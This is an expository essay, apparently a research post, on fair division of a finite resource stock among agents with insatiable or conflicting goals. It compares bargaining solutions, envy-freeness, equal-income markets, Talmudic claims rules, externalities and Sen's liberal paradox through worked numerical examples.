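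That argument applies to rivals who can walk away. It is much weaker when a single decision-maker already controls the whole stock, since no scramble will follow if the agents object. The decision-maker could then use as the fallback either "nobody gets anything", which is the kind of worst-case benchmark Hall and colleagues suggest, or an equal split. Ana already has all she wants under an equal split, so the only gains come from sharing the 32⅓ units she has no use for. This gives Ben and Cal 49.5 each again, so the two most neutral fallbacks give the same division in this example.

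### Armstrong's proposal for merging utilities

In *Gains from trade*, Stuart Armstrong deliberately makes the outcome reflect power. He imagines a deal between a republic that rules a galaxy and a slug that may own one leaf. Range normalisation would give the slug's wishes about as much weight as the republic's, which the republic would never accept. Armstrong instead sets each party's utility at 0 for the fallback and 1 for complete control over the other party's decisions, then maximises the sum. The republic could gain at most a leaf and the slug could gain a galaxy, so a leaf for the republic counts as much as a galaxy for the slug. In *Normalising utility as willingness to pay*, he describes this scale as what a party would give up to control every decision.

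What Armstrong calls the Mutual Worth solution uses the same scale as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule but looks for the largest sum instead of equal fractions. It can leave one party below its fallback, as when the largest available sum comes from utilities of 1/2 and −1/4. Armstrong argues that the parties should accept this risk. The largest sum is at least as great as the sum under equal fractions, so someone who is equally likely to be on either side of each deal does at least as well on average.

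The proposal works badly for linear goals, as readers pointed out in comments on *Gains from trade*. Suppose Ben owns 51 units and Cal owns 49, and each wants as many as possible. Control over Cal would bring Ben 49 units, so each unit counts for 1/49 on Ben's scale and, by the same reasoning, 1/51 on Cal's. A unit counts for more on Ben's scale, so he gets all 100. Now suppose someone offers Ben one extra unit and Cal five before they merge their utilities. Cal would then have 54 units to Ben's 52 and would get everything, so Ben would turn down the offer even though it increases what each of them owns before the merge.

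Armstrong replied that every rule based on a sum gives an extreme result when goals are linear, and that an agent's utility function should already include its caution about risk. He conceded that his averaging argument assumes an agent knows as little as possible about whom it will meet. An agent that expects, with equal probability, to meet a slightly richer rival or a nearly penniless one would lose everything in the first case and gain very little in the second. Armstrong also considered allowing only deals that leave nobody below their fallback. Ben and Cal would then keep their 51 and 49 units, because neither can gain unless the other loses. The proposal therefore helps least when goals are linear in resources, where conflict over a finite stock is most severe.

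### Shares that reflect contributions

In *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, the pseudonymous writer Diffractor tries to show that several of these rules have a common basis. Diffractor starts from the fact, which Critch also relied on, that any efficient outcome maximises some weighted sum of utilities, so the weights can be worked out from the outcome. When Ben and Cal get 49.5 units each, Ben's weight must be ten times Cal's. If these weights are used as an exchange rate between their utilities, the Nash rule gives them equal gains.

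Game theory offers two other rules. The Shapley value gives each agent the average amount that its arrival adds to the group, taken over every possible order in which the agents could join. The cooperative-competitive value, or CoCo value, starts with an equal split of the largest total that two agents could produce together, then adjusts each share by half the lead that one agent would have over the other if they competed.

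Suppose Ben could collect 60 units alone, Cal could collect 20, and together they could collect 100. The results, counted in units, are the same under three rules:

- The Nash rule gives each what it could collect alone, plus half of the 20 units that cooperation adds, so Ben gets 70 and Cal gets 30.
- The Shapley value pays Ben 60 if he arrives first and 80 if he arrives second, for an average of 70. Cal's average is 30.
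- The CoCo value starts from 50 each and moves 20 units to Ben, because his lead in a contest would be 40.

A follow-up post, *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, describes the Nash, CoCo and Shapley rules as special cases of each other. In the general version, payoffs depend on imaginary contests in which the agents split into two coalitions, each maximising its own utility minus the other's. Harsanyi published a similar solution in 1963. This connection explains why the rules so often agree, but it also means that under all of them an agent's share depends on its power, including its power to make threats.

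If Ana can't collect anything, the Shapley value gives her nothing, not even her one unit, because her arrival adds nothing to any group. Under the Nash rule, she would still get that unit if her consent were required, and Ben and Cal would get 69.5 and 29.5. The results differ because she has a veto only in the second case.

Those who defend giving nothing to non-contributors say that an agent with nothing to offer is not really a party to the bargain. If agents who contribute nothing still got a share, someone could demand extra shares for a pet rock or an imaginary friend, or claim to be trillions of separate cells. An agent who cares about Ana can still provide for her, because her satisfaction would be part of that agent's own goal.

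Critics answer that the principle is itself a value judgement. Many people would reject it in the case of infants or those too ill to work, and other intelligent beings might reject it too. Leaving Ana's share to the others' goodwill also leaves her unprotected if they have none. The reply about pet rocks supports having a test of who counts as a claimant, but ability to contribute is only one possible test.

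A rule based on contributions is hardest to defend for resources that nobody made. No agent produced the stars, so a contribution can only mean the ability to reach them and put them to use. The largest shares would go to whoever had the fastest spacecraft, and if Ana had no spacecraft, she would get nothing, even from a stock of 10^20 stars.

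## Fair shares judged without comparing utilities

Even without a common scale of utility, Ana can object that someone else's share is better than hers. Several tests of fairness rely on objections like this one. In these tests, each agent judges the shares by its own goals alone, so Cal's factor of ten has no effect on the results.

### Three tests and how they come apart

With n agents, the equal-division guarantee requires that no agent be worse off than it would be with 1/n of every resource. Proportionality requires each agent to get at least 1/n of the utility it would get from the whole stock. An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another's share to its own. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that envy-freeness needs only each agent's ranking of the shares. The same is true of the equal-division guarantee. Proportionality also needs numerical utilities,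 because it refers to a fraction of an agent's utility.

When Ana, Ben and Cal share 100 units and nothing is wasted, all three tests require that Ben and Cal get at least 33⅓ units each. For Ana, proportionality requires only a third of a unit, which gives her a third of the most benefit she can get. The equal-division guarantee requires a whole unit, because an equal split would fully satisfy her. Envy-freeness is the strictest test. Ana must have a whole unit or she will envy Ben and Cal, who must have equal shares, so the only efficient envy-free allocation is 1, 49.5 and 49.5.

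The tests differ more when there is a second kind of resource. Suppose Ben and Cal share 100 units of energy and 100 of matter. Ben wants to build as many machines as possible, and each takes three units of energy and one of matter. Cal can use either resource equally well, and his utility is the square root of the total number of units he has, so each extra unit adds less.

| Ben's share | Cal's share | Equal-division guarantee | Proportionality | Envy-free |
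|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 energy, 10 matter | 10 energy, 90 matter | no | no | yes |
| 90 energy, 30 matter | 10 energy, 70 matter | no | yes | no |
| 75 energy, 25 matter | 25 energy, 75 matter | yes | yes | yes |

In the first row, Ben can build ten machines. He does not envy Cal, because he could build only 3.3 with Cal's share, but he could have built 16.7 with half of each resource. In the second row, Cal's 80 units give him 63 per cent of the utility he would get from the whole stock. That is more than proportionality requires, yet he would prefer an equal split or Ben's 120 units.

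The tests would agree much more often if the value of a share were the sum of the values of its parts. Endriss notes that with two agents and such utilities, envy-freeness and proportionality are the same test. If Ben values his own part at half the total or more, he must value Cal's part at half or less.

With three agents, an allocation can meet both the equal-division guarantee and proportionality and still cause envy. Suppose Dee joins with the same goal as Ben, and each of the three starts with 50 units of energy and 50 of matter. Ben swaps 25 units of matter for 25 of Cal's energy, which lets him build 25 machines and leaves Cal as well off as before. Dee had no trading partner, so she still has her original share. She has lost nothing, but she can build only 16.7 machines and would prefer Ben's share.

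### How much a rule can promise

An agent that knows nothing about its rivals may care most about the worst result a rule could give it. Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2022), in *Guarantees in Fair Division*, explain why an equal split is often the best result a rule can guarantee. Suppose all the agents have the same goal, and any mixture of two shares is at least as good for them as the worse of the two. Then every division includes at least one share that is no better than an equal split, so a rule that treats agents alike cannot guarantee anything better.

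This argument does not work for goals with a threshold. In their example, Ann and Bob must divide ten hours of some activity. Ann's utility from x hours is x(12 − x), which peaks at six hours. Bob's is x(x − 6), so he benefits only from more than six hours, and getting some hours but fewer than six is worse for him than getting none. If everyone were like Ann, a 5–5 split would give each a utility of 35. If everyone were like Bob, a 0–10 split would leave nobody below 0. But no division can give Ann at least 35 and Bob at least 0. Bob would need either no hours or at least six, which would leave Ann with ten hours or at most four, so her utility would be at most 32.

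Bogomolnaia and Moulin also question proportionality itself in *Fair Division with money and prices* (2022). In their example, Frugal and Greedy share several identical objects and can compensate each other in cash. Any one object satisfies Frugal completely, while the objects are worth nothing to Greedy unless he gets them all. Proportionality guarantees each of them half of what the full set is worth to them. Bogomolnaia and Moulin think this is unfair to Frugal, because almost anyone could share with her while giving up little, whereas Greedy is hard to share with. They still want Greedy to have some guarantee, since he and Frugal own the objects equally.

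Two procedures treat Frugal better. In one, the agents bid for the right to propose a division, and the agent who loses the bidding chooses a part. This guarantees Frugal three quarters of the value of the full set and Greedy one quarter. In the other, the lower bidder sets a price for each object and the other agent buys whatever it wants. With 99 objects, this guarantees Frugal 99 per cent and Greedy 1 per cent. Ana resembles Frugal, so the same reasoning supports promising her more than a third of her unit. It applies less to Ben and Cal, who gain from every unit and have no threshold to reach.

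### Equal budgets and market prices

The third row of the table above comes from a procedure that economists call competitive equilibrium from equal incomes. It has four steps:

1. The decision-maker gives each agent the same number of tokens, say 100, which have no other use.
2. The decision-maker announces a price for each resource.
3. Each agent picks the share it likes best among those it can afford.
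4. If the agents want more of a resource than exists, the decision-maker raises its price. If they want less, the price falls. The agents then choose again, until demand equals supply.

For the 100 units of energy and 100 of matter, the two prices must add up to 2 tokens, because Ben and Cal have 200 tokens between them. This is what they would ask for at three pairs of prices:

| Price of energy | Price of matter | Energy wanted | Matter wanted |
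|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 300 | 33.3 |
| 1.2 | 0.8 | 68.2 | 147.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 100 |

Cal spends all his tokens on whichever resource is cheaper. When the prices are equal, he has no preference between the resources and can take whatever Ben leaves. A machine then costs 4 tokens, so Ben buys 75 units of energy and 25 of matter and builds 25 machines. Cal gets the other 100 units.

No agent envies another's share, because each could have bought it with the same budget. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong (2019), in an earlier version of *Guarantees in Fair Division*, note that competitive division also meets the equal-division guarantee. Half of each resource costs 100 tokens, so both agents could have bought that instead.

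The result is also efficient. If another allocation made Ben better off, his new share would have to cost more than 100 tokens, or he would have bought it already. If the same allocation left Cal no worse off, Cal's new share would have to cost at least 100 tokens, or he could have bought it and used the leftover tokens to do better. The two shares would then cost more than 200 tokens, but the whole stock costs exactly 200. In this example, Cal needs 100 units to be as well off as before, and the other 100 units can produce no more than 25 machines.

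The procedure gives Ben all the benefit of trading. Compared with an equal split, he gains 8.3 machines and Cal gains nothing. Cal might prefer another efficient and envy-free allocation, in which Ben builds 20 machines and Cal has 120 units. A range of divisions therefore passes the three tests, and equal budgets select only one of them.

In 1959 Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale found a connection between such markets and the Nash product, which Eisenberg soon extended. The equilibrium allocations are exactly those that maximise the product of utilities if doubling an agent's amount of every resource doubles its utility, and if a mixture of shares gives an agent at least the average utility of the shares mixed. If we measure Ben's utility in machines and Cal's in units, the product for t machines is t × (200 − 4t), which is largest at t = 25, as in the market.

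Cal's actual utility, the square root of his units, does not meet the first condition. The product t × √(200 − 4t) is largest at 33.3 machines, which would leave Cal only 66.7 units. He loses a third of his share under the Nash rule because each extra unit adds less to his utility. The market division does not change, since it depends only on which shares he prefers. Someone who distrusts utility numbers therefore has a reason to prefer the market, although it does not account for real differences in how quickly gains shrink.

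When Ana, Ben and Cal use tokens to buy the original 100 units, the price settles at about 2.02 tokens per unit. Ana buys her unit and has no use for her other tokens. Ben and Cal spend all of theirs and get 49.5 units each, so the market produces the only allocation that is both efficient and envy-free.

### Dworkin's auction and expensive tastes

In 1981, the philosopher Ronald Dworkin based a theory of justice on a market of this kind. He imagined castaways on a desert island who use equal numbers of clamshells to bid for everything on it. In *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, Williams and Otsuka say the auction continues, with lots split as finely as necessary, until everything has a buyer and nobody wants to run it again. No castaway then prefers another's bundle. Dworkin thought the auction would have no appeal if the castaways had come ashore with different amounts of money.

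Prices matter in this theory because they reflect how much other people want the things in each person's share. If many people want the same beach, whoever gets it must give up a lot of other things. Someone who wants a rocky hill that nobody else likes can have it cheaply. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-Being* (2023), a set of course notes, observes that Dworkin uses equality to defend markets, which people usually regard as a source of inequality.

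Dworkin offered this as an alternative to making people equally well off. A person who enjoys only champagne needs more money than a beer drinker to be equally satisfied, so equality of welfare would give the champagne drinker more, which Dworkin found unacceptable. Kaplow (2020), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, traces the same problem through several other theories, including Rawls's focus on shares of goods such as income and Richard Arneson's proposal to equalise people's opportunities for welfare instead of welfare itself.

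If Cal's factor of ten is real, Ben has the more expensive taste, since he needs ten times as many units as Cal to reach any given level. Leximin therefore gives him 90 units, while the utilitarian rule gives him none. Equal budgets give each of them 49.5 units, which neither compensates Ben for needing more nor penalizes him for it.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended compensation for some expensive tastes because people do not choose all their tastes. He thought someone whose upbringing has left them unable to enjoy anything cheap has had much the same kind of bad luck as someone born with a weak heart. Dworkin replied that people who value fine wine do not usually see their own judgement as a misfortune or wish to be rid of it, though he was willing to count unwanted cravings as handicaps. The distinction is hard to draw. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* ask why people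 could insure against blindness but not against having expensive tastes.

Cohen's argument is much weaker for goals that no amount satisfies. Compensation for a costly taste aims to bring someone up to the level that others enjoy, but no amount of resources would be enough for Ben. If he should get more because his goal takes more to satisfy completely, he has a case for the entire stock, and so does Cal. Equalizing their utility instead would have the same drawbacks as leximin. Designers could also secure more resources for an artificial agent by giving it a goal that takes more to satisfy, and even Cohen would not compensate people for tastes they deliberately cultivated.

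Ben might say that he has the same goal as Cal but less ability to pursue it. Dworkin addressed differences in ability with hypothetical insurance. He asked how much insurance people with equal wealth would buy against a disability if they knew how common it was but not whether they would have it, and proposed taxing and compensating people accordingly.

For a goal that is linear in resources, Dworkin's insurance device has the opposite effect from the one he intended. Suppose an agent wants as many machines as possible and is equally likely to be in Ben's position, where each unit makes one machine, or in Cal's, where each unit makes ten. The agent would give up every unit it might have as Ben in return for more as Cal. Insurance among such agents would therefore give Cal all 99 units, just as the utilitarian rule does. Agents insure against being inefficient only if their gains from each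 extra machine shrink faster than they would under a logarithmic utility function.

Michael Otsuka objects that an equal chance to insure is not enough for equality. Someone who goes blind after buying partial cover, the best on offer at a reasonable price, still envies people who can see. Otsuka accepts that if some disabilities are impossible to compensate, equality of resources would require "mutually shared misery" to remove that envy. Dworkin answered that people should face equal risks but need not end up in equal positions. If Ben loses a fair bet for all 99 units, he has no complaint by Dworkin's standard but an obvious one by Otsuka's. The complaint seems stronger when the person never had a chance to refuse the bet, and Ben had no such chance because the insurance is imaginary.

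### Unlimited wants as claims on an estate

Courts face a similar problem when a person dies owing more than they leave behind. Thomson (2014), in *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, dates the formal study of these claims problems to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. A claims rule must distribute the whole stock, giving each claimant at least zero and no more than they claim.

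A well-known rule comes from the Babylonian Talmud, the 2,000-year-old basis of Jewish law. Two people hold a garment. One claims all of it and the other claims half. The second concedes half to the first, so only the other half is in dispute. They split that equally, so the first gets three quarters of the garment and the second gets one quarter.

Another passage divides an estate among creditors who are owed 100, 200 and 300. If the estate is 100, each gets 33⅓. If it is 200, they get 50, 75 and 75, and if it is 300, they get 50, 100 and 150. Scholars argued for centuries about what connects these figures. Aumann and Maschler (1985), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of a Bankruptcy Problem from the Talmud*, showed that any two of the creditors always split their combined amount as the garment rule requires. When the estate is 200, the first two creditors have 125 between them. The one who is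 owed 100 concedes 25 to the other, and they share the remaining 100 equally, so they get 50 and 75. Aumann and Maschler proved that every claims problem has exactly one division with this property.

If wanting something counts as claiming it, Ana claims 1 unit and Ben and Cal each claim an infinite number. Five rules treat these claims as follows:

- Constrained equal awards gives everyone the same amount, except that nobody gets more than they claim. Ana gets 1 unit and the others get 49.5 each.
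- The Talmud rule does the same with half of each claim until everyone has half of what they claim, then equalises losses. Half of infinity is still infinite, so Ana stops at 0.5 and the others get 49.75 each.
- Random arrival lets the claimants arrive in a random order and take what they want until nothing is left. Ana gets her unit only if she arrives first, so her average is one third.
- Proportional division gives everyone the same fraction of their claim. It is undefined here, because no positive fraction of an infinite claim fits into 100 units.
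- Constrained equal losses makes everyone fall short by the same amount, unless that would give someone less than nothing. It is also undefined, because Ben and Cal fall infinitely short whatever they get.

Cutting Ben's and Cal's claims down to 100 solves the problem for the last two rules. Aumann and Maschler give the usual reason, that debt beyond the whole estate may be irrelevant because "you cannot get more than there is". The table shows the results for claims of 1, 100 and 100. Its last column shows what Ana gets if she wants one star and shares 10^20 stars with eight billion agents who each want them all.

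| Rule | Ana | Ben and Cal, each | Ana among eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained equal awards | 1 | 49.5 | 1 star |
| Talmud | 0.5 | 49.75 | half a star |
| Proportional | 0.498 | 49.75 | an eight-billionth of a star |
| Random arrival | 0.333 | 49.83 | an eight-billionth of a star |
| Constrained equal losses | 0 | 50 | nothing |

The choice of rule hardly matters for Ben and Cal, but it determines whether Ana gets everything she wants or nothing. Proportional division gives the same result as the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, since each reduced claim is the best outcome the claimant could have.

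Cutting claims to the amount available changes the division under some rules. Suppose 100 units are available, Ben claims 1,000 and Cal claims a million. If their claims aren't cut, proportional division gives Cal 99.9 units and equal losses gives him all 100, only because he named a larger number. Under equal awards, the Talmud rule and random arrival, any claim of 100 or more has the same effect. Thomson calls this property claims truncation invariance. It seems essential when goals have no limit, because nothing about Ben's or Cal's goal makes one large number more accurate than another.

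Thomson reports a proof that constrained equal awards is the only rule with two further properties. The first protects small claims. If there would be enough for everyone after every larger claim was reduced to the size of Ana's, she should receive her full claim. She qualifies here, because three claims of 1 unit total less than the 100 available. The second property applies when the stock turns out to be smaller than expected. Dividing the smaller stock using the original claims should give the same result as treating the shares already announced as the new claims. This is useful for resources in space, whose quantity nobody knows exactly, because correcting the estimate would not reopen the question of which claims to use.

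Those who prefer to equalise losses can object that equal awards measures only what people receive. A creditor who lent 300 and gets back 50 has lost 250, five times as much as one who lent 100 and gets back 50. Aumann and Maschler suggest that creditors think about their losses when they recover most of a debt, and about what they receive when they recover little. A finite resource can never cover most of an infinite claim, so this view also favours equal awards for insatiable agents. Ben also hasn't lent anyone anything, so it is unclear why getting less than he wants should count as a loss.

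### Whether wanting something creates a claim

Creditors have claims because someone owes them money. The philosopher John Broome holds that all claims are owed to the people who have them. He defines claims as "duties owed to the candidate herself" (quoted in Piller's *Treating Broome Fairly*) and distinguishes them from other reasons for giving someone a good. Claims can come from needs, rights or debts of gratitude, among other things, but a need does not always create a claim. Piller may need an onion for his dinner, but hardly anyone owes him one, except perhaps a neighbour he has helped in the past.

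Broome holds that fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Fairness in this sense depends only on how people are treated relative to each other, so giving nobody anything is perfectly fair if their claims are equal. He treats the requirement to satisfy claims as separate from fairness. Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, think it is part of fairness. In their example, Romeo owes Abram 20 and Benvolio 60 but has only 40 left. Giving them 5 and 15 would be as proportional as giving them 10 and 30, but it would wrong both creditors by withholding money he owes them.

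Wintein and Heilmann also distinguish a claim's amount from its strength. Abram's and Benvolio's claims differ in amount but are equally strong, because Romeo made each of them the same kind of promise. Suppose Anna worked one day a week on a joint project and Beta worked three, and the result is worth 20. Each has a claim to part of the 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so a fair division gives Anna 5 and Beta 15. Anna is not owed the full 20, so she has no complaint about getting 5. Once Abram has his 20 back, his claim is fully satisfied, even if he would like more.

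These distinctions count against treating 1, infinity and infinity as claims. Those numbers are only how much each agent could use, and Ben's appetite doesn't mean that anyone owes him anything. One way to give the agents real claims is to suppose that they own the stock jointly. Each then has an equally strong claim on the 100 units, whatever its goals, so the fair shares are equal. Once Ana splits what she cannot use equally between Ben and Cal, they again have 49.5 units each.

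Claims based on need give a different result. Ana may well have a claim to her one unit if it keeps her alive, but it is hard to see what need Ben's fiftieth unit would meet. The decision-maker could satisfy every such claim and still have most of the stock left. Nobody would be owed the rest, so fairness in Broome's sense would not determine how to divide it, and the decision-maker would need some other reason to give it to Ben or Cal.

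## When one agent's success is another's loss

In the examples so far, Ben has wanted Cal's units for himself but has never objected to how Cal uses them. Their goals would conflict more deeply if each wanted to build temples to his own god and regarded the other's temples as blasphemy. Giving Cal a unit would then deprive Ben of it and also help build a temple that Ben wants nobody to build. Economists call it an externality when one agent's use of resources affects another's goals in this way.

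Tests that compare shares mean little here. If Ben and Cal get 50 units each, neither envies the other, but Ben still has to live with the 50 blasphemous temples Cal builds. If the shares differ, whether Ben would prefer Cal's share depends on what Cal would then build with Ben's, which the test doesn't specify. The equal-division guarantee has the same problem, because the value of half the stock to Ben depends on how Cal uses the other half. A market with equal budgets charges Cal for the units he takes but not for the offence he causes.

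### A split that both would rather do without

This example ignores Ana and Cal's factor of ten. Ben uses x units for temples and Cal uses y. Each values a unit of his own use at 1 and a unit of the other's use at −k, so Ben's utility is x − ky and Cal's is y − kx. The number k measures how much an agent dislikes the other's use relative to how much he values his own, so it doesn't require comparing Ben's feelings with Cal's.

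An equal split of 100 units gives Ben and Cal a utility of 50(1 − k) each. If k is above 1, this is negative, and both would prefer to leave the whole stock unused. But neither has a reason to hold back alone, because each temple adds 1 to its builder's utility whatever the other agent does. With k = 2, both build and end up at −50.

| k | Equal split, each | If Ben gets everything | A joint use is better for both if it is worth more than |
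|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | Ben 100, Cal 0 | 0.5 per unit |
| 0.5 | 25 | Ben 100, Cal −50 | 0.25 per unit |
| 1 | 0 | Ben 100, Cal −100 | 0 |
| 2 | −50 | Ben 100, Cal −200 | 0 |

The agents may also mind each other's temples to different degrees. Suppose k is 3 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal. Both then prefer building to leaving the stock unused only if Ben gets between three and five times as many units as Cal. If the stock stays unused when they fail to agree, the Nash rule gives Ben 79 units and Cal 21. If Ben didn't mind Cal's temples at all, he would get only 42, so minding them nearly doubles his share.

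### Joint uses and moral trade

The last column of the table covers a use that both agents value, such as a hospital. If it is worth h per unit to each, spending the whole stock on it gives each 100h. If neither minds the other's temples, an equal split gives each 50, so the hospital is better for both when h is above one half. The more they dislike each other's temples, the lower the h needed for this, and once k reaches 1, any positive h is enough.

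*Convergence and Compromise*, a 2025 Forethought essay by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, uses the term "hybrid goods" for things that serve two views at once. In one of its examples, some people value only bliss and others mainly wisdom, and they agree to create a society whose members are both blissful and wise. If spending all the resources on this society gives each view 80 per cent of what it could achieve with them alone, both do better than under an even split, which would give each 50 per cent.

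A deal of this kind can work even between opponents. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) imagines two colleagues, Rebecca and Christopher, who each plan to donate $1,000, she to a gun rights charity and he to a gun control charity. Since the donations would cancel out, they agree to give both sums to Oxfam, which they both support. Here k is 1 and Oxfam is the joint use. If each thinks their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's, k is one half. Ord calculates that they should still make the deal if money for Oxfam is more than a quarter as good as money for their own cause, which matches the table.

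Ord defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. It doesn't require the parties to use a resource jointly. For example, Victoria cares mostly about animals and Paul about poverty, so she gives one per cent of her income to the poor and in return he gives up meat. Each gives up little and gets something they value highly.

Both have to trust that the other is keeping the bargain. They also have to trust that the other would not have done the same thing anyway, which is much harder to check. Forethought expects superintelligent AI to make ironclad contracts possible and to find many deals that people now miss. Such contracts would largely prevent broken promises, but they could not show what Paul would have eaten otherwise. A deal may also make things worse by the standards of people who took no part in it, though Ord expects many deals to please outsiders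 too.

Two goals that are both linear and highly specific leave little room for trade. If only temples of one exact design count for Ben, a building that honours both gods is worth almost nothing to him, so h is far below one half. Because his gains never shrink, he loses as much by giving up a unit when he has many as when he has few. Forethought points out that people with similar values can therefore have less to offer each other than people with very different ones. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship but follow different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment.

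Randomising does not help much when goals are linear. Ord describes two people who would achieve more by working together on one project, although each would rather work alone than join the other's. Tossing a coin to choose the project can be better for both than working apart, but only if they achieve more together than separately. When goals are linear, combining efforts achieves nothing extra, so there is no gain from a toss. Linear rivals who harm each other can at least gain by agreeing to stop. Those who merely compete will end up with roughly what their starting shares can achieve.

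### Sen's liberal paradox

Giving each agent a private share is one way to let it control its own affairs. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) gave everyday examples of what people should be free to do even if a majority is "nosey" enough to mind, such as choosing the colour of their own walls and sleeping on their back or their belly. He then showed that even a very weak version of this freedom can conflict with respect for unanimous preferences.

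Amartya Sen's original example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sexual content. Prude thinks the book is indecent and wants nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but he would like it even more if Prude were forced to read it.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
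| Prude | nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | nobody reads it |

If people decide for themselves what to read, Prude's choice ranks "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it", and Lewd's choice ranks "Lewd reads it" above "nobody reads it". Together, these choices rank "Lewd reads it" above "Prude reads it", but both people prefer the reverse. Sen proved that no rule that works for every combination of preferences can both follow unanimous preferences and give at least two people the final say over at least one pair of outcomes each. Mapping Ignorance, a science website, reports that the philosopher Hun Chung has extended this result to people who understand the same events in different ways. Some had hoped that allowing for such differences would soften the conflict.

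The temple builders face the same difficulty when k is 2. If each is free to use his own 50 units, they reach an outcome that both consider worse than leaving the stock unused.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and others replied that a right includes the freedom to sign it away. Prude could promise to read the book if Lewd promises not to, and Ben and Cal could agree to build nothing. Chang (2000) argues in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* that rights people can sign away follow from familiar liberal principles and remove the conflict. This seems right for Ben and Cal, who can easily see whether a temple has gone up. It is less attractive when enforcing the contract means checking what someone reads at home.

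Another reply is to ignore meddlesome preferences. Julian Blau proved in 1975 that the paradox arises only when people have them. If Prude's views about Lewd's reading don't count, Lewd can read the book and the paradox disappears. But a decision-maker who ignored such preferences completely would leave Ben and Cal at −50 each and forbid the deal that would help them both.

One proposal combines the two replies in two stages. The decision-maker first divides the stock as if each agent cared only about its own sphere. The agents can then bargain from that division using their real preferences, including the meddlesome ones. When k is 2 for both, Ben and Cal get 50 units each in the first stage and agree to build nothing in the second. When k is 3 for Ben and 0.2 for Cal, they again get 50 each, but no other division is better for both. Ben therefore gains nothing from hating Cal's temples,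 whereas he gained 37 units when the Nash rule took that hatred into account from the start.

The drawback is that Ben's utility is −100, and his objection may be justified. If Cal's worship involved human sacrifice, few people would call Ben meddlesome for objecting.

### Which preferences should count

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a majority so prejudiced that they find even the presence of a small minority disagreeable. Adding up utilities could then favour removing the minority. If removal lowers one victim's utility by 1,000 and raises each neighbour's by 0.01, total utility increases once there are more than 100,000 neighbours. Giving prejudice a thousandth of its normal weight only raises that threshold to 100 million, so Chang argues for excluding such preferences entirely. R. M. Hare, who defended counting every preference, called cases like this too fanciful to test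 a moral theory. Chang answers that the hatred need not be extraordinary if enough people share it.

Sen made a related objection by comparing two situations in which each person's utility is the same. In one, a government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one for pleasure. Anyone who looks only at the amounts of utility has to judge the two situations equally good.

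Harsanyi, though a utilitarian, accepted part of this criticism. He thought we must give other people weight in our decisions out of general goodwill towards them, and goodwill towards a sadist can't oblige anyone to help him hurt someone else. He therefore excluded sadism, envy, resentment and malice, which he said had "no claim for a hearing". Any rule for dividing a large stock of resources seems to need at least this exclusion, because otherwise an agent that enjoyed others' misery could claim resources to produce it.

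Dworkin wanted to exclude much more. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own goods and opportunities, from external preferences about what other people get. A white applicant might support a law school's exclusion of black students because it improves his own chances, or because he despises them. Dworkin would count only the self-interested reason, since counting contempt would make people's prospects depend on how much others respect them. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that ignoring external preferences undercounts the people who hold them. Chang thinks Dworkin's charge of "double counting" is circular, but reaches a similar conclusion, arguing that preferences based on unequal concern contradict the reason for counting everyone equally.

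Dworkin's rule excludes all external preferences, including kind ones such as Victoria's concern for animals and a parent's partiality for a child. The loss is smaller if the decision-maker counts the affected beings directly. If animals are claimants, their suffering matters whether or not Victoria minds it, and the victims of human sacrifice have a far stronger objection than Ben does. But this does not help someone who cares about a wilderness or a god, because there may be no victim to count. Chang would still let people's moral views shape their own lives. For example, someone may ask not to see pornography in the street, without getting a say over what others watch in private.

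### A universe for each agent

In *Personal Universes*, Yampolskiy (2019) proposes avoiding the problem of combining agents' values. A superintelligent AI would run a separate simulated world for each agent and keep adjusting it to suit that agent. Occupants could visit each other's worlds, or share one if they accepted a common set of values, and could later "divorce". He argues that nobody would have to compromise even on small details, and that if the AI running one world failed, the damage would stay inside that world.

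Giving each agent its own simulated world would remove many ordinary conflicts. If two people want the same beach, each can have a copy. But the worlds would all draw on the same finite computing power, and Yampolskiy lists its allocation among the unsolved problems. He cites an estimate by Bostrom that our supercluster of galaxies has enough energy for trillions of such worlds. That is more than a hundred for every person alive, which is plenty for anyone who wants one good life but not enough for two agents who each want to fill their world with as many happy minds as possible. They would still have to divide the computing power, and every rule for doing so would raise the same difficulties as before.

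Separate worlds also don't help agents whose goals concern what happens elsewhere. Yampolskiy calls his solution strictly superior for every agent that does not value others getting less of what they want. But Prude objects only to one particular thing that Lewd enjoys, and has no general wish for Lewd to be dissatisfied. Two private universes full of temples leave Ben and Cal at −50 each, just as an equal split did. Keeping them ignorant of each other's worlds would not help, because their goals concern what exists and not what they believe. For the same reason, a perfect imitation of a friend does not satisfy someone who wants the real friend.

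Yampolskiy would let occupants be kings or villains in their own universes. This is harmless if the other inhabitants feel nothing, as he suggests they might. If they can suffer, they also have a claim to resources, and a villain's universe would imprison them. The proposal works best for people who care mainly about their own experiences, and even then it needs limits on whom they can create.

### Threats

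An agent that makes a threat proposes to do something only because someone else would hate it, whereas Ben builds temples because he wants them. In Forethought's example, Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, so she threatens to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Whether he complies or refuses, Bob will probably consider the world worse than if Alice had never existed.

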